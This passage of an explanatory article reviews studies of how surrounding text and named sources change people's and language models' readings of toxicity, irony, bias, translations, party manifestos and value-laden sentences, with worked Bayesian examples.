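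The content of the surrounding text probably matters most. In a sample of tweets whose toxicity judgements changed, Anuchitanukul and colleagues found that 69% of the shifts towards non-toxic occurred in neutral contexts, while negative contexts were the most common reason for shifts towards toxic. A swear word can look like an attack without the friendly chat around it, and a sarcastic reply can look polite if the insult before it is removed. Because removing context can cause errors in either direction, a user can't correct for it by applying a fixed adjustment to the answer.

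### Current models and the word "you"

These studies measured people's judgements, and models can react differently than people do to the same context. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared seven language models with human raters on comments from the Civil Comments archive. The models often mistook direct address for hostility. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 called "You're lecturing a fence post" toxic but not "They're lecturing a fence post". Among comments that most raters had found harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it or a related form at least four times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%.

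Replies further down a thread use "you" more often, which made Haiku's results show conversations growing more toxic as they go on, although the human ratings show no such rise. Giving Haiku the previous comment as well increased this error from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of reply, even though the "you" in a reply is usually the person who wrote that comment.

Context also had opposite effects on people and models. Raters who saw only the replies found them toxic 2.48 times as often after a toxic comment as after a civil one. Among raters who also saw the preceding comment, the ratio was higher, at 3.36. Haiku's ratio fell from 1.46 to 1.24 when it was given the preceding comment. The model seems to treat a toxic reply as milder when it is shown next to a toxic comment.

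Context helps models more when it supplies a fact they lack. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) reports that four models all missed the toxicity of a Serbian comment meaning "Why did they elect a sick person?" They all flagged it once they had a note explaining that it was about a politician struggling through an interview. Across 4,500 comments, such notes added an average of 12 percentage points to the share of toxic comments the models caught. That figure alone doesn't prove the models read the comments better, because a model that flags more comments of every kind will also miss fewer toxic ones.

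### Removing the story from an ironic remark

Hu and colleagues tested which kinds of indirect language depend most on context to be understood. Their multiple-choice questions give a story of one to three sentences, a remark by one of the characters, and several possible interpretations. In one story, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The choices include the correct interpretation, that he doesn't want to listen to them, and the literal one, that he enjoys the fighting.

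The researchers then deleted the stories and gave the remaining material to 30 people and three language models. Both people and models lost the most accuracy on irony. An ironic remark can be read literally or as meaning the opposite, and only the situation shows which reading is right. Accuracy also fell considerably for polite lies and evasive replies like Jane's, but less for indirect requests and metaphors. Hu and colleagues suggest that hints such as "I am getting cold" are so conventional that people understand them without a story, and that metaphors depend more on general knowledge.

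The test probably understates the loss, because the answer options still gave clues. Someone who has never read about the car can see that one option mentions the children's arguments. A user who pastes an isolated sentence into a chatbot usually provides no answer options.

The models in that experiment are now outdated. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) used the same questions with their stories intact. GPT-4o still did worse than people on irony with ordinary prompts, but it matched them when the prompt drew on a theory of how listeners work out implied meanings.

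People still outperform more recent models on harder material. Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Really Didn't Get That?*, collected indirect and playful comments from four Chinese social media platforms. They found that the comments rarely made sense in isolation, and many looked ordinary or even nonsensical without the preceding posts. They used eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to help write 4,735 questions about the comments, and human annotators checked each question. The models then answered questions that other models had drafted, with the preceding posts in view. They averaged 68.7%, and the best scored 81.4%, while people scored 90.8% on a sample. The models often identified a comment as ironic but got its target or point wrong.

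Hong and colleagues chose comments that depend on context and are easy to misread, so these scores don't apply to ordinary prose. The scores do show that restoring the surrounding text may not be enough when the meaning is indirect.

### Bias in a plain statement of fact

It is especially hard to tell whether an isolated sentence is biased, because a writer can slant an article by choosing which facts to include. van den Berg and Markert (2020), in *Context in Informational Bias Detection*, study this *informational bias* in 300 news articles on 100 events, each covered by Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. Annotators who read the full articles had found such bias in 1,221 of 7,977 sentences.

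One of those sentences describes the politician Mike Huckabee: "He was the longest-serving Arkansas governor, from 1996 to 2007." The wording is neutral, but the annotators marked it as biased because it appears in an article about Huckabee's decision to run for president, where it reflects well on him. Van den Berg and Markert note that the same fact could count against him in an article about older Republicans losing touch with younger voters. A model given only the sentence has no good basis for labeling it biased in either direction.

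The researchers trained classifiers to find biased sentences, giving them different amounts of context. With the sentence alone, the F1 score, which combines the share of biased sentences found with the share of flagged sentences that are biased, was 42.2. Adding neighbouring sentences lowered the score, probably because the researchers had too little training data for that method. Adding the full article barely helped, and only adding the articles from all three outlets on the same event improved the score significantly, to 44.1.

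Those systems are old and none of them did well, so the size of the gain is little evidence of how much context would help current models. The pattern still makes sense, because readers can't tell from one article which facts it omitted that competing articles included. The classifier that saw single sentences also found 55% of the biased passages inside quotations but only 28% of those outside them. Quotation marks may have served as a clue, and a plain fact like Huckabee's record has no such marker.

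### Contexts invented for odd sentences

A sentence read alone can also seem more nonsensical than it is. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, took 200 sentences from linguists' collections of deliberately odd or impossible examples and had two small language models invent a situation in which each would make sense. People rated the sentences from 1 (nonsensical) to 7 (makes sense), first alone and then with the invented context.

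Contexts written by Microsoft's Phi 4 Mini raised a sentence's rating 72.7% of the time, compared with 76.4% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. With either model, average ratings rose from about 3.9 to about 5.4. "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" went from 1 to 6 after Llama described lightning that made the objects in a portrait seem to move. Neither model's context helped with "Every eggplant wasn't dropping by every mall." Sentences that already made full sense tended to get slightly lower ratings in context.

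The raters agreed with one another only weakly, and each gave both ratings in a row, which may have encouraged a higher second score. Still, the rise in ratings is large, and none of these contexts came from the sentence's author. If a small model can invent a setting that makes sense of a thunderstorm running a portrait, a large one can easily do so for a disputed line from a report. The coherence of an isolated reading is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

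### Translations judged by the sentence and by the document

Machine translation research offers a clear example of how reading sentences in isolation can hide errors. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of human and machine translations on a test set. By that standard, its system had reached parity.

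Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that the usual practice of scoring single sentences had concealed the difference between machine and human translation. They asked professional translators to compare the same system's output with human translations, sometimes one sentence at a time and sometimes as whole articles. When judging which version better expressed the original meaning, the translators preferred the machine's version in 50% of single-sentence comparisons and showed no significant preference for either. With whole articles, they preferred the machine's version in only 37% of comparisons and significantly preferred the human one.

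One article was about an app that the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. A reader who sees only one of these sentences can't tell that the name changes.

Translation systems have improved greatly since then, and many evaluators now see whole documents. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough for evaluators to notice incoherence. Professional translators scored English-to-Korean translations out of 100, passage by passage. The average score was 85.6 when they saw each passage alone, 86.1 when they saw it in a document by a single translator, and 86.9 when they saw it in a document patched together from several translators' work. The incoherent documents therefore scored no lower than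 the coherent ones.

Yet people could see the incoherence. Kim and colleagues showed three raters pairs of matching extracts and asked which one read like the work of a single consistent translator. The raters chose the coherent extract 87.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that the scoring method gave people no way to record what they had noticed. The experiment covers one language pair and one kind of incoherence, but its lesson applies to anyone who pastes a full document into a chatbot and asks about one sentence. The answer may not reveal a problem with how the sentences fit together, even if the model has read them all.

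### Why a low average can mislead

In the toxicity studies, context changed the verdict on about 5% of the Wikipedia comments and news posts and 13% of the tweets. These rates understate the risk of removing context from disputed sentences, because most comments are clearly harmless with or without it. A better measure for disputed sentences is the rate among comments that looked toxic with context, without it, or both, which can be calculated from the published counts.

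| Study | Changed verdicts, as a share of all comments | Changed verdicts, as a share of comments found toxic in either condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 13 of 250 (5%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Menini and colleagues | 1,070 of 8,018 (13%) | 1,070 of 1,671 (64%) |

In both studies, context changed the verdict on nearly two thirds of the disputable comments. Rater error inflates these figures. If only 55% of the changes on Twitter really depended on context, as Anuchitanukul and colleagues judged, the Twitter share falls to about 35%, still far above 13%.

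The news posts show the same pattern. By Yue's count, raters found 7.2% of the replies in that collection toxic in isolation and 1.2% toxic when they could see the previous post. At least five out of six replies that looked toxic alone no longer did in context, though the change of raters may explain part of the difference.

These percentages do not apply directly to safety reports or news articles, where the question is different and the text is usually less heated, but the reasoning does, because disputed sentences are not a random sample.

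Sometimes a reader can tell from a sentence alone that context is missing. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a post alone, how much seeing the previous post would change people's ratings of it. The 250 posts it picked from about two million were more sensitive to context than 250 random ones. A user can similarly check for an "it" with nothing to refer to, a "granted" without its "but", or words in quotation marks. Other omissions, such as the number of tests in Report B, can't be detected from the sentence.

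## How a named source changes the judgement of the same words

Isolating a sentence also hides its source. To measure the effect of naming a source separately, researchers keep the words the same and change only who is said to have written them.

### One statement, ten possible authors

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested how a named source changes the judgement of the same words by four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, DeepSeek Reasoner from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a model from the French company Mistral. The models first wrote the statements to be judged. The researchers asked each model 50 times for "the right position to hold" on each of 24 topics, including lockdowns, health care and Taiwan's sovereignty, which produced 4,800 short paragraphs.

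Each model then rated its agreement with every paragraph from 0 to 1 and gave a brief reason. In one condition, the prompt named no author. In the other nine, it attributed the paragraph to "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models by name. The four models rated 4,800 paragraphs under all ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

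Attributing the paragraphs to an unspecified language model changed each model's average agreement by less than one percentage point, but attributing them to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell the most, by 6.18 points compared with no named author. The effect was much larger on international politics, which covered Taiwan and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

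| Model | Change in agreement on international politics when the author is "a person from China" |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.43 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.22 points |
| Mistral | −4.51 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.64 points |

These percentages come from the preprint. The journal version, *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (*Science Advances*, November 2025), gives the same numbers of statements and ratings.

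The Chinese model, DeepSeek Reasoner, reacted most strongly against Chinese authors, and its explanations suggest a reason. Grok 2 had written a paragraph in favour of recognising Taiwan as an independent state. DeepSeek Reasoner gave it 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation for the 0% was that a Chinese individual would be expected to support the One-China Principle, under which Taiwan is part of China.

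Other nationalities could have the same effect. Grok 2 gave a paragraph supporting universal public health care 95% agreement when it was attributed to "a person" but 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", because the paragraph didn't match the American system. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors than with unattributed ones.

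Germani and Spitale infer that the models guess which view a person of that nationality would hold, then judge the statement by that view. They chose these examples to illustrate the pattern, so the examples don't show how often a label causes such a large fall. But the average fall of 24 points shows that the effect goes well beyond a few odd cases.

### Why agreement among blind models is weak evidence of neutrality

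When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of a statement-writing model with a rating model, and usually around 95%. Germani and Spitale compare this to the wisdom of crowds and argue that the models are less ideologically divided than public debate suggests. A user might go further and conclude that if several chatbots agree about an unattributed sentence, their reading must be neutral.

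The experiment can't support that conclusion because the models rated only paragraphs that they or similar models had written as the right position, never the opposite position. A model that agrees with almost anything would also have scored above 90%. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, identify a bias towards agreeing with the statement in the prompt, whatever the question.

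Models can also agree because they share a political lean. *Large Means Left* (2025) tested models on the statements in the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that matches voters with parties. It found that larger models had a stronger left-leaning bias, and that a model's country of origin had no significant influence. Agreement between models from rival companies or countries is therefore not independent evidence.

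A high average can also hide disagreement. With no author named, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with Grok 2's statements on Taiwan was only 56.26%, compared with 91.7% for its own statements on the same topic, so the difference must come from the text. Withholding the name removes the effect of the source, but DeepSeek Reasoner's own view on Taiwan still affected its ratings.

### Party names in Austrian manifestos

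Someone who pastes in a disputed sentence often wants to know what position it takes, which is a separate question from whether the model agrees with it. Political scientists also have to identify positions when they classify sentences from party manifestos.

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten people 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed the real party names and references to neighbouring sentences, then added a party name at random or left the statement unlabelled. A typical statement read "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", with "Greens" or another party's name after "We" in the labelled versions. The coders classified each statement's position on immigration and multiculturalism as positive, negative, or neutral/unclear.

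Coders judged the statements more positively when they saw the Greens' name attached and more negatively when they saw the far-right Freedom Party's. The names of the centre-left Social Democrats and centre-right People's Party had no detectable effect. The results suggest that coders used the party name as a shortcut when a statement was ambiguous.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. Each model labelled all 200 statements when they were attributed to each of the four parties and when no party was named. The researchers ran every prompt ten times in a fresh session and took the majority label.

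Naming the Greens as the source made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to label a statement positive, and naming the Freedom Party made them 17.2 points more likely to label it negative. The names of the two centrist parties also affected the models' labels, but not the people's. Naming the Social Democrats, for example, raised the models' share of positive labels by 6.7 points.

In the original experiment, the Green name raised the human coders' chance of choosing "positive" by 22 points. The effect on the models was about twice as large, at 45.6 points, when Vallejo Vera and Driggers used the same statistical specification as the human study. The 13.9-point figure, which makes the models look less biased than people, comes from a specification that leaves out differences between the statements.

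The average effect is 13.9, lower than the 45.6 for a typical statement, because many statements are so clear that no party name would change their label. According to the published coefficients, the Green name raises a typical statement's chance of a positive label from about 14% to about 60%. Even the matched comparison may exaggerate the difference between models and people. Taking the majority of ten runs removes much of the models' random variation, while each person labelled a statement only once, and the effect of a cue is easier to see when labels vary less at random.

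The journal version, *LLMs as annotators* (2025), adds several tests. When shown the Social Democrats' name, GPT-4o changed 18% of its "neutral" labels to "positive" and none to "negative". People changed a similar share of theirs, but in both directions, as one would expect from ordinary inconsistency. The models still reacted to party names when instructed to ignore the party.

The researchers also added party names to 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, most of them on less divisive subjects. The choice of party made no systematic difference for these statements. Party names seem to matter most when the model has learned what each party is likely to say on the subject.

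### Newer models

All the models in these two studies are now old. Later experiments show that source cues can still affect newer models, but they used different kinds of text and were designed to answer different questions, so they don't settle whether a current model would repeat the Austrian result.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports a preregistered study, meaning its plan was public before data collection began. Models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rated the strength of short policy arguments, producing 2,976 ratings, each from a separate request. The study pairs each of two texts with each of two sources, because a model with a fixed preference for one source should show the same rating gap between the sources on both texts.

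GPT-6 Sol showed no such fixed preference. These are its average ratings of two arguments about AI policy, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Named source | National-security argument | Civil-rights argument |
|---|---|---|
| CODEPINK, an anti-war group | 0.359 | 0.742 |
| College Republicans | 0.639 | 0.721 |

The gap between the sources is 0.28 on the first argument and 0.02, in the other direction, on the second. Loi suggests that the model marks an argument down when the source seems unlikely to have made it, although the study doesn't isolate that cause. Claude Sonnet 5's source gaps also changed with the text, on German and Swiss topics. GPT-4o's gaps barely changed on any pair tested, so newer models aren't always less sensitive to sources than older ones. Every argument had a named source, so the study can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered a rating or the College Republicans' name raised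 it.

Other results are more reassuring. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave models a moral view and varied its stated source. Older models adopted the view far more often when it was presented as their own earlier judgement, but the effect was much smaller in five newer models. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and models judged the reasoning in comments on news headlines, and labels giving the comments' source biased the people more than the models. The party-cue result therefore doesn't justify claiming that models are generally more suggestible than people.

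*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) discusses an experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which three commercial models, including Claude and Google's Gemini, graded blog posts. Scores rose when the label named Claude as the author and fell when it named Gemini, even if the label was false. Because the labels were real product names, the models may have been reacting to what they had learned about each product. The result therefore doesn't show that Claude favours itself or that Gemini is biased against itself.

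Users can't rely on a model's explanation to mention the influence of a named source. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models grading answers favoured those labelled as written by an expert, a human, a language model and an unknown author, in that order. Their written explanations hardly ever mentioned the label. DeepSeek Reasoner's open appeal to the One-China Principle may therefore be unusual, and a name may have influenced a model's judgement even when its explanation discusses only the argument.

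### When a name is evidence

A press release on the research news service idw about Germani and Spitale's study recommends running a question with and without the source. If the results change, according to the release, "you've likely hit a bias". The comparison is useful, but a changed result is weaker evidence of bias than this suggests, because the same words can mean different things from different speakers.

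Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." The speaker could be promising to help immigrants or to keep them out, and the party's name is a reasonable clue to which. Bayes' rule shows how much weight the clue deserves. Let *W* be the welcoming meaning, *R* the restrictive one, *s* the sentence and *c* the source. Then

$$\frac{P(W \mid s, c)}{P(R \mid s, c)} = \frac{P(W \mid c)}{P(R \mid c)} \times \frac{P(s \mid W, c)}{P(s \mid R, c)}.$$

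The left side gives the odds of the welcoming meaning once the reader knows both the words and the source. The first fraction on the right gives the odds based on the source alone, and the second shows how well the words fit the welcoming meaning compared with the other meaning.

Suppose nine in ten Green statements on immigration are welcoming and nine in ten Freedom Party statements are restrictive. If a vague sentence on immigration fits both meanings equally well, the probability of each meaning depends only on the source. The sentence is 90% likely to be welcoming if it comes from the Greens and 10% likely if it comes from the Freedom Party, so a reader who changes the label when the party changes is reasoning correctly.

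One clear statement from the experiment promises incentives for people with a migration background to train as teachers. If a party is 100 times as likely to write this with a welcoming aim as with a restrictive one, the odds of a welcoming meaning are 900 to 1 from the Greens and about 11 to 1 from the Freedom Party, or probabilities of 99.9% and 92%. The source still changes the probability, but the label should be the same for both parties.

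A source cue should have a large effect on vague sentences and a small one on clear ones. Human coders fit this pattern when they used party names to interpret ambiguous statements. The lack of a party effect on less divisive subjects, where knowing the party helps the reader little, fits it too. The models fit it only partly. They often changed neutral labels, which is consistent with the pattern if those statements were unclear. But the OpenAI models were also more likely than people to change a label from positive to neutral when they saw the Freedom Party's name.

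Even correct use of Bayes' rule depends on accurate expectations, and Vallejo Vera and Driggers point out that researchers can't inspect what a model has learned to expect from each party. Those expectations can also distort the finding. If a researcher wants to know whether the Freedom Party has softened on immigration, and the model reads vague sentences as restrictive because the Freedom Party wrote them, the result will partly reflect what the model already assumed. That is a good reason to anonymise manifestos before classifying them, even if some individual sentences become harder to interpret.

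### What the words say, what the author meant and whether it is true

The Taiwan example is harder to defend as inference. The paragraph openly supports independence, so the author's nationality can hardly change its meaning. Nationality is also a weak clue to one person's opinion in a country of more than a billion. At most, the mismatch justified doubt that a person from China had written the paragraph, which was actually written by Grok 2. DeepSeek Reasoner instead responded with complete disagreement with the paragraph itself.

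Loi argues that a model should assess separately how good the argument is, how credible the source is, and how plausible it is that this source made the argument. A model that mixes these up can even treat a reason to believe an argument as a reason to doubt it. When people argue against their own apparent interests, readers often have more reason to believe them. For example, a conservative institute's case for a carbon tax may be more persuasive than the same case from an environmental group.

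Suppose a reader sees only the publisher's name and the sentence from the two safety reports, "We found no evidence that the model deceived users". Before seeing them, the reader thinks the system is as likely to deceive users as not. The publication rates below are invented.

| Publisher | Chance of publishing the sentence if the system doesn't deceive users | Chance if it does | Resulting probability that it doesn't |
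|---|---|---|---|
| The company selling the system | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| A university laboratory | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| A competitor | 20% | 2% | 91% |

The competitor is the least likely to publish the sentence but provides the strongest evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances, not on how surprising it is to see the sentence from that publisher. A model that gave the sentence less weight because competitors rarely praise a rival's product would make the same mistake as DeepSeek Reasoner.

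Loi adds that this reasoning works only if the attribution is genuine and the source had something to lose. The source's identity also matters less when readers can check the evidence themselves. If all of Report B is available, readers can see that two clean tests prove very little, whoever ran them. The publisher's name then matters mainly for judging whether the report describes the tests honestly and completely.

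Models don't seem to apply these principles consistently. In an earlier, exploratory audit, Loi had Claude Sonnet 4 rate arguments about Germany's constitutional limit on public borrowing. The model lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the named source was a leader of the centre-left SPD, because the argument seemed inconsistent with the party's views. In another conversation, it raised its rating of an argument for loosening the limit from 0.65 to 0.75 when the named source was Christian Lindner, a fiscally conservative former finance minister, because his change of mind seemed to show how serious the problem was. The model gave no rule for when a surprising source should raise a rating and when it should lower one.

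Asking a model about several sources in the same chat may create or enlarge differences between its ratings. Loi's auditing program usually presented one source after another in the same conversation, so the model could see its earlier ratings. In two runs of this kind on AI regulation, Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of a single argument varied by 0.25 and 0.30. In another run, the program deleted the earlier answers before each new source, and the ratings varied by only 0.03. Three runs are weak evidence, but anyone who tries the comparison can avoid the possible problem by starting a new chat for each source.

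Whether a change in the answer is a mistake depends on what the user asked. If the user asked what the words say, the source may show who "we" are and which system "the model" refers to, but it should rarely matter otherwise. If the user asked what the author meant, the source can help settle an ambiguity. If the user asked whether the passage is true, the source can matter a great deal, especially when the reader has to take the author's word for it.

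The experiments don't always separate these questions. The Austrian coders had to say whether a statement "conveys" a positive or negative stance, which could refer to the words or to the party's intention, so a coder who used the party's name may have been answering a reasonable version of the question. Germani and Spitale asked for agreement, which is closer to a judgement of truth, but DeepSeek Reasoner's explanation instead addressed whether a Chinese person would be expected to say such a thing.

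When a question has a known answer, researchers can test whether naming a source helps. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) keeps the evidence and the objection the same, varies only who is said to have raised the objection, and checks whether the additional changes in the answer correct errors or create them. It also cites work by Mammen and colleagues, who found that misleading endorsements do more damage when the endorser claims more expertise. A disputed sentence usually has no known correct reading, so if the model's reading changes with the name, the user has to judge whether the name was relevant to the question.

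## Whether more surrounding text improves a model's reading

A user worried about source bias can delete the company's name and still paste in the rest of the document. The studies of toxic comments and irony found that people often need the surrounding text to understand a sentence, but a model won't necessarily read the sentence better with that text in its prompt.

### One sentence with three amounts of text

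In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso asked five models to identify the human values expressed in sentences from news articles and party manifestos. The models chose from 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and societal security. A sentence can express several values, and about half express none. The models saw each target sentence alone, with up to two sentences on either side, or with its document, which averaged 28 sentences. The input always identified the target sentence, and only the text around it changed.

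Two of the models are versions of DeBERTa, which assigns labels instead of writing replies. Yeste and Rosso trained both on about 45,000 labelled sentences. The other three, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral Large, are general-purpose language models that received definitions of the values but no worked examples or training for this task. People who paste a sentence into a chatbot usually use it this way.

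The scores are *macro-F1* scores. For each value *k*, precision $P_k$ is the share of the model's labels for that value that are right, and recall $R_k$ is the share of the sentences expressing the value that the model finds. Then

$$F1_k = \frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k + R_k}, \qquad \text{macro-}F1 = \frac{1}{19}\sum_{k=1}^{19} F1_k.$$

If a model finds half of the sentences that express tradition, and a quarter of its "tradition" labels are right, its F1 for tradition is 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.75, or 0.33. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all 19 values with equal weight, although the test set has 1,151 sentences expressing societal security and only 30 expressing humility. A few sentences about a rare value can therefore change the overall score.

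| Model | Sentence alone | Two neighbours on each side | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base (trained) | .260 | .280 | .285 |
| DeBERTa large (trained) | .242 | .207 | .280 |
| Gemma 3 12B (prompted) | .198 | .194 | .181 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (prompted) | .215 | .193 | .171 |
| Mistral Large 123B (prompted) | .208 | .216 | .202 |

Both trained models did better with the full document than with the single sentence in all three of their training runs. All three prompted models did worse with the document. Each of their scores comes from one run, and Mistral's drop of .006 is too small to mean much, but Qwen lost a fifth of its score. Scores also didn't rise or fall steadily as the amount of text increased. The larger DeBERTa did worse with four neighbouring sentences than with the sentence alone, but better with the document, while Mistral did best with the neighbouring sentences.

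Even when more context raises a model's score, it can introduce many new mistakes. The smaller DeBERTa scored higher with the full document than with the sentence alone. Switching to the document changed the set of labels for 52.8% of sentences. Of those, 25% went from wrong to exactly right, 18% went from right to wrong, and the rest were wrong both times. Per 100 sentences, the document corrected about 13 and made nearly 10 wrong that had been right. That is a real gain for a researcher labelling thousands of sentences, but a weak reason to prefer the full-context reading of one disputed sentence.

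The document helped this model most with hedonism, tradition and "face" (protecting one's public image). It made almost no difference to freedom of thought. Yeste and Rosso suggest that the surrounding text matters most where a sentence names an event or a stance but not the motive.

### Does the added text have to be relevant?

Yeste and Rosso also added text from outside the document. They wrote 58 short entries that define the values, give advice on labelling and contrast values that are easy to confuse. For each input, software picked the two entries closest to it in meaning. Adding these entries raised every model's score by .013 to .030 at every amount of context.

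The gain could have come from the relevance of the two entries or simply from having some moral vocabulary in the input. To find out, the researchers replaced them with two random entries from the same collection, and they retrained DeBERTa so that it could get used to the random ones. These are the scores with the document in view:

| Model | No entries | Random entries | Relevant entries |
|---|---|---|---|
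| DeBERTa base (trained) | .285 | .311 | .314 |
| Gemma 3 12B (prompted) | .181 | .182 | .202 |

Gemma improved only with relevant entries, while DeBERTa improved with almost any entries. A whole article had hurt a prompted model's performance, but two well-chosen passages helped somewhat.

Nobody ran the matching control on the document itself, which would have surrounded the target with sentences from an unrelated article. The trained models may therefore have improved for some reason other than the content of the neighbouring sentences, and Yeste and Rosso accept that the gain could come from the added length rather than the added information.

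Relevant text can also mislead a model. In one article, a minister argues that the country needs immigration to maintain its living standards. Given only that sentence, the smaller DeBERTa labelled it "caring". Given the article and two entries on societal security as well, it labelled the sentence "societal security", which matched the annotators' label. Elsewhere in the same article, a commissioner concedes that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. For that sentence, the entries led the model to add "societal security" incorrectly.

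### How much the annotators had read

All of these scores measure agreement with human annotators, so it matters what the annotators saw. Yeste and Rosso write that each sentence "is annotated on its own", but the annotators' instructions, set out in *Values in News and Political Manifestos* (Reitis-Münstermann, Schulze Brock and colleagues, 2024), allowed some use of context. Annotators worked through whole documents, mostly articles of 400 to 800 words. They had to find values within a single sentence, and could go beyond it only if it was very short and made no sense without its neighbour. If a phrase suggested several values, they were to look first for the one that the context supported most strongly. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes annotators reading the texts and marking passages in them.

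The labels are therefore judgements about single sentences by people who had the full context. A model that sees only the sentence lacks information that the annotators had, but a model that sees the document can wrongly credit the sentence with a value that only its neighbours express. This would lower its score even if it had understood the article perfectly. Yeste and Rosso didn't measure how much of the prompted models' decline comes from this, but it is a plausible cause, and the remedy would be to ask a clearer question rather than provide less text.

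The three prompted models are also old by now, and the prompt let them output only a list of labels, without reasoning. Yeste and Rosso call the scores a lower bound for that reason. Naming the values in a sentence is also a different task from judging how much the sentence proves. The number of tests in Report B has little to do with which values "We found no evidence that the model deceived users" expresses, but it determines how much the sentence should reassure anyone.

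### Political bias and private information

Results on other tasks differ. Maab, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Media Bias Detection Across Families of Language Models*, used the same news articles as van den Berg and Markert, but prompted general-purpose models instead of training classifiers. With a detailed prompt, adding context raised GPT-4's F1 score for spotting informational bias from 53.2 to 67.9 out of 100.

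The design probably inflates this apparently large benefit. Some of the context was the sentences before and after the target, but much of the rest was sentences about the same person or topic that annotators had given the same bias label as the target. Choosing those sentences required knowing the right answer, which a user who wants to know whether a sentence is biased doesn't have.

The two conditions also used different sets of sentences. The researchers counted 16% of sentences as biased in the set without context and 44% in the set with it. F1 tends to be higher when biased sentences are more common. A model that called every sentence biased would score 28 on the first set and 61 on the second. GPT-4's accuracy, the share of sentences it labeled correctly, rose by only 2.5 points.

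In individual cases, context has both helped and hurt GPT-4's reading. "On that same day, Obama had lunch with Clinton" seems innocent on its own, but not beside its neighbouring sentences, one about a denial of impropriety and the other about a prison term. GPT-4 misread the sentence alone but got it right with those neighbours. It read "I'm very frustrated" correctly alone but got it wrong when shown the sentences on either side.

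In *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, Graehl (2026) describes training a model to find names, addresses and other personal details in 35 languages so that software can black them out. Training one version partly on inputs with neighbouring sentences raised its score by 1.1 points. Graehl then added almost 50,000 training texts, most of them single sentences. After that, showing the model the preceding sentence lowered its score by 0.44 points, so the final version reads each sentence alone.

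Both differences are small and only just distinguishable from chance. Still, the result makes sense, since a telephone number looks the same in any document. It also shows that context can help one version of a model without helping others at the same task. The frontier models that produced many of the training labels saw the whole paragraph, to help them work out who was who. Graehl's tagger learned from those labels and then worked without the context.

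### Experts reading manifestos out of order

*Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (Benoit, Conway and colleagues, 2016) reports a much larger comparison with human readers. Experts coded all 18,263 sentences of 18 British party manifestos from 1987 to 2010 as economic policy, social policy or neither, and then placed the policy sentences on a five-point scale, from left to right or from liberal to conservative. They first read each manifesto in its natural order. About a year later, they coded the sentences again in random order, without being told which manifesto each came from. The researchers combined the codes into a position for each manifesto, and the positions from the two rounds correlated at 0.98.

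These experts always saw the two sentences on either side of the one they were reading, so their results don't show that readers can do without the document. The text was also not fully anonymous, because many manifestos mention their own party by name and the researchers left those mentions in to avoid changing the meaning.

The figure of 0.98 also describes 18 manifestos, not 18,263 sentences. If a reader scores 1,000 sentences from a manifesto, and removing the document moves each score by a full point, up or down with equal chance, the average will typically move by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03 points. The manifesto's position would stay almost exactly the same even though the reading of every sentence had changed. Averaging hides such errors as long as they don't tend to go in one direction.

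An average can hide a lot of disagreement among experts about individual sentences, so it doesn't help settle how to read any one of them. Six of the experts coded the manifestos of 1987 and 1997, and they did not agree even on the policy area of about 65% of the sentences. Yet positions calculated from all the experts' codes correlated at 0.91 with independent surveys of where the parties stood on the economy.

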